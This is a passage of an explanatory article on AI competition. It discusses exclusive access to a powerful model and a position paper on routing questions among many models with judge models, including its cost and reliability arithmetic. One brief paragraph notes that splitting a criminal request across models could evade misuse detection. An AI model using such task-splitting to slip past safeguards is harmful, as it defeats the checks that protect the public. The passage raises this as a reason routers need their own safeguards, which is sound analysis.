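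Companies left off the list could still get much of the benefit. A neutral laboratory could run the model on their software and report the flaws it found, without giving them the model. They would have to trust the laboratory with their code, but that would probably be easier than trusting a developer partly owned by their competitors. The case for exclusive access would also weaken once the partners had fixed their worst flaws, or once attackers had a similar model.

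Singh wants Anthropic to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which could cover how long exclusive access lasts and whether partners use Mythos to improve their own products. The Justice Department has less expertise in judging whether a model is dangerous, so a security agency could assess the danger while a competition authority examines the list of partners.

### Routing questions among many models

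Access to the most powerful model would matter less if people could get equally good answers from a group of smaller ones. *Beyond Monoliths*, the 2025 position paper, proposes a system in which "judge" models score many other models on qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. A "router" then uses the scores to send each question, or each step of a larger task, to a suitable model.

The argument that a router would increase competition is fairly strong. A start-up with an excellent legal model would not need to build a general chatbot to find customers, because the router would send it legal questions. Users would not have to learn which model was best at each task or pay for several subscriptions. Large developers could no longer keep customers just by being good enough at everything.

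There is also evidence that routing saves money. *Beyond Monoliths* cites a router called CARROT, which predicts the cost and quality of each model's answer before choosing a model. On a standard test, it scored higher than any single model across a range of costs. Another system, FrugalGPT, asks one model at a time and stops when a judge accepts the answer. The paper reports that it cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality.

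Suppose a small model costs one cent per question and gives a good enough answer 70 per cent of the time, while a frontier model costs ten cents. Asking the small model first, and the frontier model only when the judge rejects its answer, costs an average of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents, plus the cost of the judge. But a bad judge would either waste money on the frontier model or accept poor answers. Experiments with the RouterBench benchmark, which the paper also cites, showed that a router's quality depends heavily on its judge.

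The paper argues that breaking a task into steps improves safety because it gives supervisors more places to check the work, leaves no single model in control, and makes an untrustworthy model easy to replace. These ideas are plausible, but the experiments the paper cites test only cost and quality. Six of its ten authors also work at Martian, a company that builds routers.

Splitting a task among several models could make misuse harder to detect. Each part of a criminal's request might look harmless on its own, and only the router would receive the whole request. The router would therefore need its own safeguards.

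The paper also compares its judges to a jury, whose majority is more reliable than any one member. If three independent judges were each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. But the paper accepts that many specialised models will derive from the same foundation models. If the three judges shared a foundation model and made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

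Routing would not necessarily slow the race at the frontier either, because the hardest questions would probably still go to the most capable models, giving their developers reason to keep improving them. The paper even suggests that a group of specialised models could reach AGI earlier than a single general one, which people who want more time for safety work would see as a drawback.

Routing could help competition, but the paper concedes that a few companies might come to control the routing itself. A dominant router would decide which developers got customers, and it could favour a developer it partly owned. Competition authorities might then have to require the router to publish its scores and treat all developers alike.
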